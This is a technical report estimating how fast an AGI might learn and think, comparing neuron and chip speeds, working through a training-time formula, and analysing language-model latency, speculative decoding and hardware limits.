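# Brain speed and AGI speed: could machines learn much faster than people, and what would that do to AGI timelines?

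## What it means for a machine to learn faster than a person

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Forecasts of when it will arrive usually focus on how much computing power it needs and how soon researchers will find the right methods. The time the system would spend learning also matters, but it gets less attention. A person takes about 20 years to become a capable adult. If the first AGI has to acquire its abilities in a similar way, its developers might wait 20 years, two years, or two weeks for it to finish learning.

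The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has considered nearly that whole range. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes raised the possibility that training would take decades, but thought it might well go much faster. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guessed that a future system with brain-like learning algorithms would get from "birth", meaning a random starting state, to adult human level in "maybe a couple weeks". If training takes decades, AGI will arrive decades after somebody works out how to build it, whereas a few weeks of training would hardly affect the date.

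Twenty years is a round number, and the true figure depends on the skill. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (2017), a review of 58 publications, found that hunter-gatherer children can collect food competently by adolescence at the latest, while big-game hunting may take a lifetime to master. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (2026) cites research on the Tsimane, a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, who had acquired most of their skills by age 20. It also cites a study of more than 1,800 people in 40 places, mostly men, whose hunting skill peaked in their early thirties. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, wrote that people take close to two or even three decades to become productive, depending on the work. Byrnes suggests a lower figure, observing that the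 smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults. Anything from 15 to 30 years seems defensible, and the choice matters little next to the factors of ten and a hundred discussed below.

### Fast workers and many workers

Suppose a clerk takes an hour to check a form. A thousand such clerks check a thousand forms an hour, and so does one clerk who works a thousand times as fast. Both have the same throughput, which is the total work finished in a given time. They differ in latency, the time one job takes from start to finish, because the fast clerk checks each form in 3.6 seconds instead of an hour. If each form requires the result of the previous one, the fast clerk still finishes all thousand in an hour, but the thousand clerks need a thousand hours because only one of them can work at a time. Only serial speed, which is how fast one step can follow another, shortens a chain of dependent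 steps like this.

Most jobs mix the two kinds of work. Sotala cites Amdahl's law from computer science, under which *n* processors speed up a job by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of the job that can run in parallel. If nine tenths of the job can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it slightly less than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. But Sotala also notes that extra processors can let a computer tackle a larger problem in the same time, or the same problem in finer detail.

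*Superintelligence 5* (2014), notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, applies the distinction to minds. Someone whose mind ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

Computers also separate learning from use. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, contains a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters from data. Running the trained network produces answers to questions without changing the parameters. A network that answers in a second may have taken months to train, so a faster answer is not evidence of faster training. A brain, by contrast, keeps learning while it works, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to do the same.

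However, software needs to be educated only once. Sotala contrasts the decades a child needs with how quickly anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom writes that every new biological brain starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. The 20-year question therefore concerns the first AGI, and a second could be ready as soon as somebody copied the files.

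The length of that first education can be measured in wall-clock time or subjective time. Wall-clock time is time by an ordinary clock outside the machine, and subjective time is the amount of human-speed experience the machine gets through. In Sotala's example, a mind with twice the serial power of a brain might experience two seconds for each second of ours. Even a 10% lead would give a mind more than an extra month of experience each year. For her "lifetime anchor", the forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses a human upbringing, which she counts as 30 "subjective years", to estimate the computation needed to train AGI. Byrnes explains the phrase with the example of a brain simulation running at ten times normal speed, which would get through all 30 in three years of wall-clock time.

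Ten copies of a machine running at human speed also accumulate ten subjective years in one calendar year, but each copy has only one year of experience. Whether that is as good as ten years of experience in a single copy is the same question that came up with the clerks.

A short training time makes it easy to confuse timelines with takeoff. A timeline is an estimate of the date by which AGI will exist. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level, or just below it, to far above it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that the new kind of AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", but that it will then take at most about two years to go from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. These estimates are compatible because the long wait is for somebody to discover the algorithm, and a two-week training run would not bring that discovery forward.

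### Faster signals, faster thought, faster learning

Arguments that machines will outpace people often conflate faster signaling, faster thinking and faster learning. For example, in the TED talk *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control Over It?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) asked the audience to imagine an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He argued that because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, the machine should think about a million times faster, and so do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is about 19,000 years, but the weak point is the inference that faster circuits mean equally faster thought.

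The duration of a thought depends on both how fast the components signal and how many steps must happen in sequence. Brains need few sequential steps. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second takes not much more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen, because a huge number of slow neurons work in parallel. A machine with components a million times faster, but an algorithm that needs a million times as many sequential steps, would think at human speed.

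Communication between components can also reduce the speed advantage of machines. Byrnes estimates that silicon chips are around ten million times faster than brains, but a published estimate of the brain's signal traffic, which Byrnes examined, implied that the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite simulate a brain in real time. Byrnes did not think this settled the matter, because much of the traffic would stay within a single chip and a good algorithm need not imitate every neuron. Both reasons for expecting fast thought depend on the particular machine and software, so chip speed alone does not establish them.

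Fast thought also doesn't guarantee fast learning. Harris's machine is already as capable as a team of trained researchers when the week begins, so its education is over. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's illustration of a brain emulation (a working software copy of a brain) that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Presumably it, too, starts with some education. An equally fast mind that knew nothing would first need experience, possibly far more than a child needs, and some of that experience would come no faster than it does for people. In the same passage, a dropped teacup seems to the emulation to take hours to reach the carpet. If the emulation wanted to study how teacups break, it would see no more of them break in a day than a person watching would.

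A machine could also learn faster than a person without thinking any faster. Bostrom lists memory sharing as an advantage separate from hardware speed. A billion copies of a program might synchronise periodically, so that each gains what any of them learned during the previous hour. Those copies could run at an ordinary human pace. However, Bostrom points out that transferring memories directly requires a standard format, which the first brain emulations would lack.

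### A formula for training time

Since learning time depends on several quantities that vary independently, it helps to write them down. The formula below is this report's own, and it is bookkeeping, with no theory of learning behind it:

**T = E × q / (v × p) + W**

T is the wall-clock time, in years, that the machine takes to reach the level of a capable adult. E is the years of experience a person needs to reach that level. The factor q is the amount of experience the machine needs divided by the amount a person needs, so it is above 1 if the machine learns less from each hour than a person does and below 1 if it learns more. The factor v is the speed of one copy relative to a person, and p is the effective number of copies learning in parallel. W is the waiting time, in years, that no computer can shorten.

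The word "effective" matters in the definition of p because parallel copies raise p only to the extent that their learning can be merged. In the discussion under the 2021 essay, Byrnes imagined ten copies of a model at the level of an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. If the developers can then combine the copies into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in turn, p is 10; if nothing merges, p is 1, however many machines they run. Byrnes expected something in between, because some lessons have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation.

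For W, Byrnes considered a case in which AGI required the model to control a real robot for tens of thousands of hours, one after another. At 20,000 hours, W would be about 2.3 years. Byrnes thought this case highly unlikely, and expected videos, books and virtual environments to supply most of the experience.

Suppose a machine needs the same 20 years of experience as a person, runs at ten times human speed, learns as a single copy and never waits. Then E = 20, q = 1, v = 10, p = 1 and W = 0, so T is two years. Each further row of the table changes only one of these terms.

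| Change | Calculation | T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 1 / (10 × 1) + 0 | 2 years |
| Human speed, v = 1 | 20 × 1 / (1 × 1) + 0 | 20 years |
| A thousand times human speed, v = 1,000 | 20 × 1 / (1,000 × 1) + 0 | about 7 days |
| Twenty times the experience, q = 20 | 20 × 20 / (10 × 1) + 0 | 40 years |
| A hundred effective copies, p = 100 | 20 × 1 / (10 × 100) + 0 | about 7 days |
| Three years of waiting, W = 3 | 20 × 1 / (10 × 1) + 3 | 5 years |

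Speed and copies are interchangeable here, as long as p counts only the copies whose learning merges. Needing much more experience than a person can cancel the gains from both. With v = 10, p = 100 and q = 1,000, the machine gets through experience a thousand times faster than a person but needs a thousand times as much, so it still takes 20 years. Waiting time, W, is added to the total, so neither speed nor copies shorten it. If W is three years, a machine with Harris's millionfold speed gets through the rest of its education in about ten and a half minutes, but the total is still three years.

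In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes bases the "couple weeks" guess on a speed-up of "100+-fold" over people, from a mix of serial speed (v), parallel learning (p) and the various inefficiencies of human upbringing (a q below 1). A speed-up of exactly 100 turns 20 years into 73 days. Reaching 14 days takes a combined factor of about 520, roughly five times the minimum in the footnote.

The formula ignores that a developer with a fixed stock of chips may have to give up some speed to run more copies, or the reverse. It also adds the whole of W, which overstates the total if the machine can learn something else during some of the waiting. T covers only one successful training run, not the research before it or any failed attempts. Byrnes guessed that developers might need as few as one or two full-length runs, after many smaller experiments to settle the details.

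## Neuron firing rates compared with processor clock rates

In the training-time formula, v is the speed of one copy of the machine relative to a person. People who expect v to be enormous usually compare neurons with transistors, the tiny switches in chips. A neuron sends at most a few hundred signals a second, while a transistor can flip billions of times a second. Both numbers are about right, but the ratio ranges from about a million to ten billion depending on which property of a neuron one chooses.

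### How fast neurons signal

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along a fibre (the axon) to other neurons. Most neurons are quiet most of the time. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* puts the average at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, based mainly on the brain's energy use. Spikes take a lot of energy, and the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) uses only enough for about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Extending this to the whole brain gives 0.29, or 1.8 on a high estimate.

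That range may be somewhat low. As a check, AI Impacts divided firing rates recorded in cats and monkeys by ten, assuming that electrodes miss the 90% of neurons that hardly ever fire. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) reviews recordings that don't favour active cells and reports far fewer silent ones. In one study of mouse cortex, for example, 14 out of 106 neurons were silent, and the distribution Levenstein and Okun fitted to that study implies a mean of about seven spikes per second. People may differ from mice, but *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median of 2.0 spikes per second across 1,854 recordings from people doing memory tasks, which is at the top of the AI Impacts range.

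Neurons can fire much faster in bursts. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, tested 92 neurons of an especially fast type in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. They injected increasing current until the spikes began to fail. On average, the neurons sustained 338 spikes per second for half a second. The shortest gap between two spikes corresponded to a rate of 453 per second on average, and 856 in the fastest neuron.

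For serial speed, though, the firing rate matters less than the delay before one neuron affects the next. Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, recorded from pairs of connected neurons and found a delay of about 1.1 milliseconds between a spike in the first and the start of a response in the second. A response doesn't always make the second neuron fire, so passing a signal on takes longer. In *Complex Events Initiated by Individual Spikes in the Human Cerebral Cortex*, effects that had to pass through other neurons took about 10 milliseconds to reach their target. One step of neural processing therefore takes roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds.

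Signals also take time to travel along axons. Some axons have a fatty insulating sheath called myelin, which speeds up the signal. According to *Preclinical Evidence for the Role of Botulinum Neurotoxin A (BoNT/A)*, a review of nerve injury, insulated axons carry signals at up to 120 metres per second and bare ones at 0.5 to 10. Few connections in the brain come near 120. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* gives a rough estimate of 13 metres per second between areas of the human cortex. In a study of 17 people, *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow* (Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found a few fast connections among many slow ones. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* puts the length of the brain's long fibres at up to about 15 cm, which a signal travelling at 13 metres per second covers in 11 or 12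 milliseconds.

### The same quantities in a chip

A chip's clock is a regular electrical signal that keeps the chip's parts in step. At 1 gigahertz (GHz), close to the rate of processors used for AI, it ticks a billion times a second, or once per nanosecond. Signals travel at more than half the speed of light in wires and at about two thirds of it in glass fibre. At half the speed of light, a signal covers 15 cm in one nanosecond.

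| Comparison | Brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate and clock rate | 0.1 to 2 per second | 1 billion per second | 500 million to 10 billion |
| Bostrom's peak firing rate and clock rate | 200 per second | 2 billion per second | 10 million |
| Highest sustained rate in Wang and colleagues' average neuron, and clock rate | 338 per second | 1 billion per second | 3 million |
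| Delay from one neuron to the next and one clock tick | 1.1 milliseconds | 1 nanosecond | 1.1 million |
| Signal speed over long distances | 13 metres per second | 150 million metres per second | 11 million |

The first row gives the largest ratios but is the least relevant to speed. A neuron that fires once in ten seconds doesn't take ten seconds to respond to its input. It may have had no signal to pass on. The average firing rate helps estimate how much signal traffic a brain produces, but the delays are a better guide to how fast it can carry out a chain of steps.

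One neural step and one clock tick also involve very different amounts of work. A neuron combines thousands of inputs before it fires, while a clock tick is long enough for only a short sequence of transistors to switch. Anyone who uses these ratios to argue about thinking speed has to account for this difference.

### From Bostrom to a 10,000-fold claim

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the classic comparison of neuron and processor speeds, in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces. Bostrom compares neurons, which peak at about 200 spikes per second, with a 2 GHz processor, which is ten million times faster. He also compares axons, which carry signals at 120 metres per second, with light, which travels at 300 million metres per second. If any two parts of a system must exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain has to fit into about a tenth of a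 cubic metre, whereas an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet.

In that passage, Bostrom concludes only that a brain cannot quickly carry out a computation that needs a long sequence of steps, not that machines will think ten million times faster. Many practically important algorithms need such a sequence, and a mind with fast serial hardware could run them alongside the pattern recognition that brains do well.

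In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes applied the same seven orders of magnitude to training. He argued that the brain's algorithms must be extremely parallel, because its slow components could not run them otherwise. Even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing this work among processors, components ten million times faster would still let them run a simulation 100 times faster than a brain. Byrnes described this as an argument from "general principles" and said he had no expertise in parallel computing.

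The boldest figure comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They start with a billion transistor switchings per second, allow 1,000 operations for the work of one spike, and compare the result with a neuron that fires 100 times a second:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

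The book argues that a machine could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a brain, even on modern hardware, assuming 1,000 transistor operations per neuron spike. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website, explains that these operations are switchings that happen one after another, though any number of transistors may switch at the same moment. In its hypothetical example, hundreds of transistors hold the state of one neuron and change 1,000 times in a row for each spike, because 999 interactions along the spike's path each affect the next. The page describes this assumption as very generous to the brain. It presents the comparison as a lower bound on what physics allows, not a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would take.

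### Why a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one

The best reason to take these ratios seriously, as Byrnes points out, is that a fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing a little of each one's work in turn, but many slow processors cannot imitate a fast one. A calculation of a million steps, each needing the result of the one before, takes a millisecond at 1 GHz and one step per tick. At one step per millisecond, about the best a chain of neurons could manage, it takes nearly 17 minutes, and extra neurons don't help. Sometimes a more parallel method gives the same answer, but often nobody knows one.

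The asymmetry means that software for a chip can use every method available to a brain and some that are not. Byrnes's example is a central pattern generator, a circuit of perhaps 30 neurons that pass a wave of activity around in a loop forever. A programmer could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections. But if the circuit's role in the larger algorithm is just to produce a regular rhythm, the programmer can write a single line instead:

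y = sin(ωt + φ)

Here t is time, ω sets how fast the wave repeats, and φ sets where in the cycle it starts. Byrnes compares the longer method to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating each transistor in a pocket calculator.

A 1 GHz processor that spends 1,000 ticks on each neuron can update 30 neurons in 30 microseconds, while the neurons themselves, at 100 steps a second, take 10 milliseconds per step. The same processor could simulate at most 10,000 neurons at normal speed. A human brain has around 100 billion, so imitating one at normal speed would take ten million such processors, and running it 10,000 times faster would take 100 billion, one for every neuron. The figure in the book therefore depends on a machine with as much parallel hardware as the brain has neurons. Skipping inactive neurons would reduce the number of processors, but fast components alone would still not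 be enough.

The shortcut in the sine-wave example could get around it if it worked for the rest of the brain, but somebody would have to know what the rest of the brain is computing. The answer is obvious for a hypothetical rhythm generator, but nobody can yet write down the equivalent line for the circuits that learn a language. In the 2021 essay, Byrnes explicitly assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm that people can understand but have not yet worked out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer pocket calculators as everyday evidence that machines outpace brains, but calculators are fast because people already knew exactly how to do arithmetic.

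### The dispute on LessWrong

In September 2025, Max Harms asked in *Max Harms's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, what was wrong with the 10,000-fold passage. One critic, EigenGender, had called it an "egregious error", and another "utterly false". As Harms understood them, the critics accepted that transistors are much faster than neurons but objected to using this to measure thinking speed, because a spike might stand for much more computation than the book allowed for.

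Harms replied by distinguishing total work from serial work. If a neuron does more computation than expected, a machine of fixed size takes longer to imitate it. But with enough hardware to run the parallel parts simultaneously, the time depends only on the longest chain of dependent operations. A participant in the thread thought one spike might take far more than 1,000 transistor operations, possibly billions. Harms answered that the number of transistors working side by side didn't matter, and saw no reason why one spike should need so many operations in a row.

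A rough calculation supports Harms here. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the number of connections in the brain at 180 to 320 trillion, which implies some 1,800 to 3,200 inputs per neuron. Adding up 3,000 numbers takes 2,999 additions, but a machine can do them in 12 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on. At eight clock ticks per round, that takes about 100 ticks and leaves 900 for whatever else a neuron does. How much else it does is unclear. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for what it takes to simulate a neuron deciding whether to fire, but the two would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 switchings in series.

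The critic who had written "utterly false" later withdrew the objection. The critic had always accepted that AI could run faster than people, and had objected only to inferring this from transistors. Another user, Max H (not Harms), changed the critic's mind with an argument about power density, the power a device uses for its size. Chip designers have been pushing against physical limits on heat, component size and clock speed for years. The brain evolved to run far below such limits, in effect at a very low clock rate. Max H estimated very roughly that silicon has 10,000 times the brain's power density. Once software can run the brain's algorithms at all, there should be a lot of room to run them faster. The critic came to think that the book's argument pointed in the right direction and was fine to use.

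However, this argument leaves out efficiency. Higher power density produces faster thought only if silicon does about as much thinking per unit of energy as a brain does. In the 2021 essay, Byrnes estimated that simulating a brain at normal speed on existing hardware would take 200 kilowatts, against about 20 watts for a real one. That 10,000-fold disadvantage would cancel Max H's 10,000-fold advantage, so a brain-sized block of chips would think at human speed. Both numbers are uncertain. Chips have become much more efficient since 2021, and Byrnes expects a direct implementation to need far less computation than a neuron-by-neuron simulation.

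### Fitting the brain's work into a fast machine

A machine that runs at 10,000 times brain speed also has to move information 10,000 times faster. AI Impacts multiplied the number of connections in the brain by the average firing rate and got 18 to 640 trillion signals a second. The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 23 trillion on a comparable test, and Byrnes found a figure of about 100 trillion for 2021. A machine at 10,000 times brain speed would need 1,800 to 64,000 times the 2021 figure. If neurons fire more often than AI Impacts assumed, as the mouse data suggest, the shortfall is larger.

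Byrnes also estimated that if a brain were divided among 400 chips, each handling a cube 13.5 mm across, the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times smaller than the total. This might remove most of the shortfall, although Byrnes warned that some of the inputs were very uncertain.

The size of the machine also limits its speed. A long-distance signal in the brain takes about 11 milliseconds. In a machine running at 10,000 times brain speed, the same signal must arrive in about 1.1 microseconds. A signal in a wire travels roughly 170 metres in that time, so a large building full of chips would meet the limit. At ten million times brain speed, the signal could travel only 17 cm, so the whole machine would have to be about as small as a brain. Bostrom's full ratio is therefore much harder to reach than the 10,000 in the book, even ignoring the problem of cooling.

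### How many steps fit into a quick reaction

Human reaction times give an independent check on how much of the brain's work is serial. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. If each step took only the 1.1 milliseconds between one neuron and the next, about 230 steps would fit in that time. At a more realistic 10 milliseconds per step, 25 steps would fit. Fewer are available for deciding, because signals also need time to reach the brain and travel back to the finger. A touch on the hand, for example, takes about 20 milliseconds to reach the cortex, according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*.

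This fits Bostrom's estimate of at most a hundred or so sequential operations in under a second. In those few steps a person can recognise a face or catch a falling cup, so the brain must be doing an enormous amount at each step. The small number of steps helps the case for fast machines. If each of 25 steps took 1,000 clock ticks, a 1 GHz machine with enough parallel hardware would finish in 25 microseconds, 10,000 times faster than the person. But because each step does so much, a machine copying the brain's method would need a great deal of parallel hardware.

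We can't infer much about slower thinking from reaction times. An hour of work on a proof is long enough for 360,000 steps of 10 milliseconds, and nobody knows how many of them depend on earlier ones. If hard thinking often requires long chains of dependent steps, fast serial hardware would help most with the work that takes people longest.

### What this means for v

If v were 10,000 and the other terms in the formula stayed at human values, 20 years of learning would take about 17.5 hours. A machine that fast seems physically possible. Signals travel through wires quickly enough, a thousand clock cycles is a reasonable allowance for a spike, and no known law limits thought to the speed of neurons.

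But Yudkowsky and Soares note that the simplest device they describe, in which fixed circuitry determines which neurons fire next, would never learn anything. To learn, a machine has to store, fetch and rewrite its connections, which on real chips takes far longer than flipping a transistor. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, makes the related objection that a single clock tick is too short for any useful computation. The 10,000-fold figure is best read as a speed that a purpose-built machine might reach once somebody knows which algorithm to build into it. Finding v for a system that exists today requires timing that system.

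## How quickly a large language model takes one step

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text one token at a time. A token is on average about three quarters of an English word. Each new token takes one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. Because every token depends on the ones before it, a copy of the model can't begin the next pass until it has finished the last one. The time a pass takes therefore limits how fast a single copy can write or reason. Estimates of this time range from under a millisecond to 20 milliseconds, and much of the disagreement is about how long a company is willing to leave expensive chips idle.

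### Inside a forward pass

Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer. It represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and revises the list in a series of layers, about 100 in a large model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes the result. Most of the work in both parts is multiplying the list by matrices, which are grids of parameters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four multiplications per layer that have to happen in order, because each needs the result of the one before. Some designs run the two parts at the same time, which reduces this to two. With 100 layers, a forward pass therefore takes 200 to 400 multiplications in sequence.

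A forward pass takes time for arithmetic, for fetching the parameters from memory and, if the model runs on several chips, for passing results between them. The arithmetic often takes the least time. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about a thousand trillion operations per second and fetch 3.3 trillion bytes per second. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds. Fetching the 70 billion bytes takes 21 milliseconds. If the chip served one user this way, its arithmetic units would be idle over 99% of the time.

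Companies avoid most of this waste by handling many users' requests in one batch, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for everybody. With about 150 requests in a batch, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. The chip then produces about 7,000 tokens a second in total, but each user still gets 47. To produce tokens faster for one user, the company has to divide the model among many chips, so that each fetches only a small share of the parameters.

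### Twenty milliseconds, or less than one

In the January 2024 post on clock speeds, Erdil added up the delays on the A100, the H100's predecessor. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. But reading from the nearest store of data on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With these delays and the overhead of starting a job, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication big enough to use most of the chip's arithmetic capacity takes at least 100 microseconds. For a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer, that gives

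200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

or 50 tokens per second. Erdil described this as not too far from human reading speed. That seems a little unfair to the machine, since a person takes about a quarter of a second to read a word, and 50 tokens per second is around nine times as fast.

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had reached a much lower number in 2022 by assuming that a company could spread each multiplication over as many chips as it liked. Suppose engineers cut a large matrix into square blocks with *m* numbers on each side. Each chip gets one block and applies it to a batch of *b* requests. If the chip does *C* operations per second, fetches *M* bytes per second and uses two bytes per number, then:

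Arithmetic time = 2*m*²*b* / *C*

Memory time = (2*m*² + 4*mb*) / *M*

The 2*m*² bytes are the block itself, and the 4*mb* bytes are the inputs and outputs. To keep the chip fully busy, the arithmetic must take at least as long as the memory traffic, which means that 2/*m* + 1/*b* can't exceed *M*/*C*. The smallest job that meets this condition has *m* = *b* = 3*C*/*M*, and it takes

2 × (3*C*/*M*)³ / *C* = 54*C*²/*M*³ seconds.

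An A100 does 312 trillion operations and fetches about 2 trillion bytes per second, so one matrix multiplication would take 0.7 microseconds if the network between machines were fast enough to keep up. Steinhardt estimated 1.2 microseconds with a realistic high-end network, and four or five after allowing for imperfect efficiency and other delays. At four or five microseconds each, a model with 160 multiplications in a row would finish a forward pass in about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with the 250 milliseconds a person needs for a word. The formula doesn't include the width of the matrix because a wider matrix is split across more chips, roughly 500 to 2,000 for the large models of 2022.

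Steinhardt's realistic figure for one multiplication, four or five microseconds, is about the same as Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds. Two hundred multiplications at that minimum would take 0.9 milliseconds. Erdil arrives at 20 milliseconds because each multiplication has a fixed overhead of a few microseconds, which wastes most of the chip's time unless the multiplication itself takes much longer. The 20 milliseconds therefore assumes that chips are used efficiently one at a time, and a company that accepted more waste could go faster.

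### Paying for speed with idle chips

Steinhardt also calculated the size of the speedup. If engineers shrink both the blocks and the batches by a factor of *k*, each chip has *k*³ times less arithmetic to do but only *k*² times less data to fetch. Fetching then takes longer than the arithmetic, so the multiplication runs *k*² times as fast, but the chip uses only 1/*k* of its arithmetic capacity. With *k* = 2, the model runs four times as fast at half the efficiency. With *k* = 5, it runs 25 times as fast, and each token takes five times as much chip time.

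With a fixed stock of chips, each copy would write 25 times faster (v in the formula for training time), but total output would fall to a fifth, so the chips could run only 1/125 as many copies. This would slow down work that copies can share, but it might greatly speed up a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

If the rule held without limit, a company could make an LLM as fast as it liked by buying more chips. Erdil takes up the obvious question of why nobody does this. The answer is in the delays that Steinhardt had set aside, while noting that they would matter eventually. When several chips share a multiplication, they have to combine their partial results before the next one can start. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the paper by the research group that published it, gives a delay of 30 microseconds for one such exchange on a machine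 with eight H100s. The exchange takes that long even if the chips have only a single byte to combine. A model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer therefore needs at least

100 × 2 × 30 microseconds = 6 milliseconds

per token, or 167 tokens per second, before it has done any arithmetic or fetched any parameters. More chips don't reduce this delay at all.

They can even increase it. In a simplified version of the model, Erdil assumes that chips pass results along in a ring, with a delay of one microsecond per hop. The number of chips in each exchange grows with the square root of the total number, N. The time per token is then

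*L* × *r* × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + *S* / (N × *B*)

where *L* is the number of layers, *r* the exchanges per layer, *S* the size of the model in bytes and *B* the memory speed of one chip. The first part grows as the company adds chips, and the second part shrinks. The table applies the formula to a model with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, running on H100s.

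| Chips | Exchanging results | Fetching parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

Going from 2 chips to 26 makes the LLM five times faster, but with 100 chips it slows down again. A better arrangement than a ring would reduce the slowdown. But the simple formula leaves out the fixed time it takes to start each exchange between chips (6.8 microseconds with the fastest method available) and each multiplication (about 4 microseconds). Erdil's full model includes these delays and gives a maximum of 152 tokens per second for this LLM, even if each parameter takes up only one byte.

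The simple model's predictions fit measured speeds. It implies that an LLM's speed falls with the square root of its size if it uses all its parameters for every token. Google's best times for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds, close to what this rule predicts. The simple model also implies that speed rises only with the cube root of memory speed. Groq's chips have about 24 times the memory speed of an H100, so they should run LLMs about 2.9 times faster. In practice, they ran LLMs two to three times faster than the best service on NVIDIA chips.

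I think this settles most of the argument about ordinary AI chips. Steinhardt's rule works up to a point, but fixed delays make it fail long before an LLM reaches a thousand tokens per second, at least for large models on hardware like the H100. If AGI needs a hundred times as many parameters as a current LLM, the square-root rule implies that it would run about ten times slower on the same hardware.

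### Guessing several tokens ahead

Companies can avoid some of the delay with speculative decoding. A small, fast LLM drafts the next few tokens, and the large one can then check them all in a single forward pass because it doesn't have to wait for them one by one. The procedure accepts each drafted token with probability *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability the large model gives it and *q* is the probability from the small one, or always if *p* is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. The resulting text follows exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

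Erdil found that models in Meta's Llama series typically accepted 70% to 90% of drafted tokens. If the chance is 80% for each token and the draft is five tokens long, a round produces on average

(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.4 tokens.

If the large model takes 6 milliseconds per pass, as in the example above, and the small one takes 1, a round lasts 6 + 5 × 1 = 11 milliseconds, or about 3.3 milliseconds per token. That raises the speed from 167 to around 300 tokens per second. Epoch AI likewise estimates that the method can double the speed at the same cost. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, so it would presumably be smaller for reasoning that a weaker model can't predict well.

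### Speeds in 2026

In April 2023, Steinhardt timed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at 370 words per minute, close to the 380 words per minute (8.4 tokens per second) that Steinhardt used as the speed of human thought. Steinhardt forecast that the leading LLMs of 2030 would run at five times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times, because going much faster would bring little practical benefit. Under the *k*² rule, paying five times as much for computation could make them 25 times faster still, or 125 times human speed.

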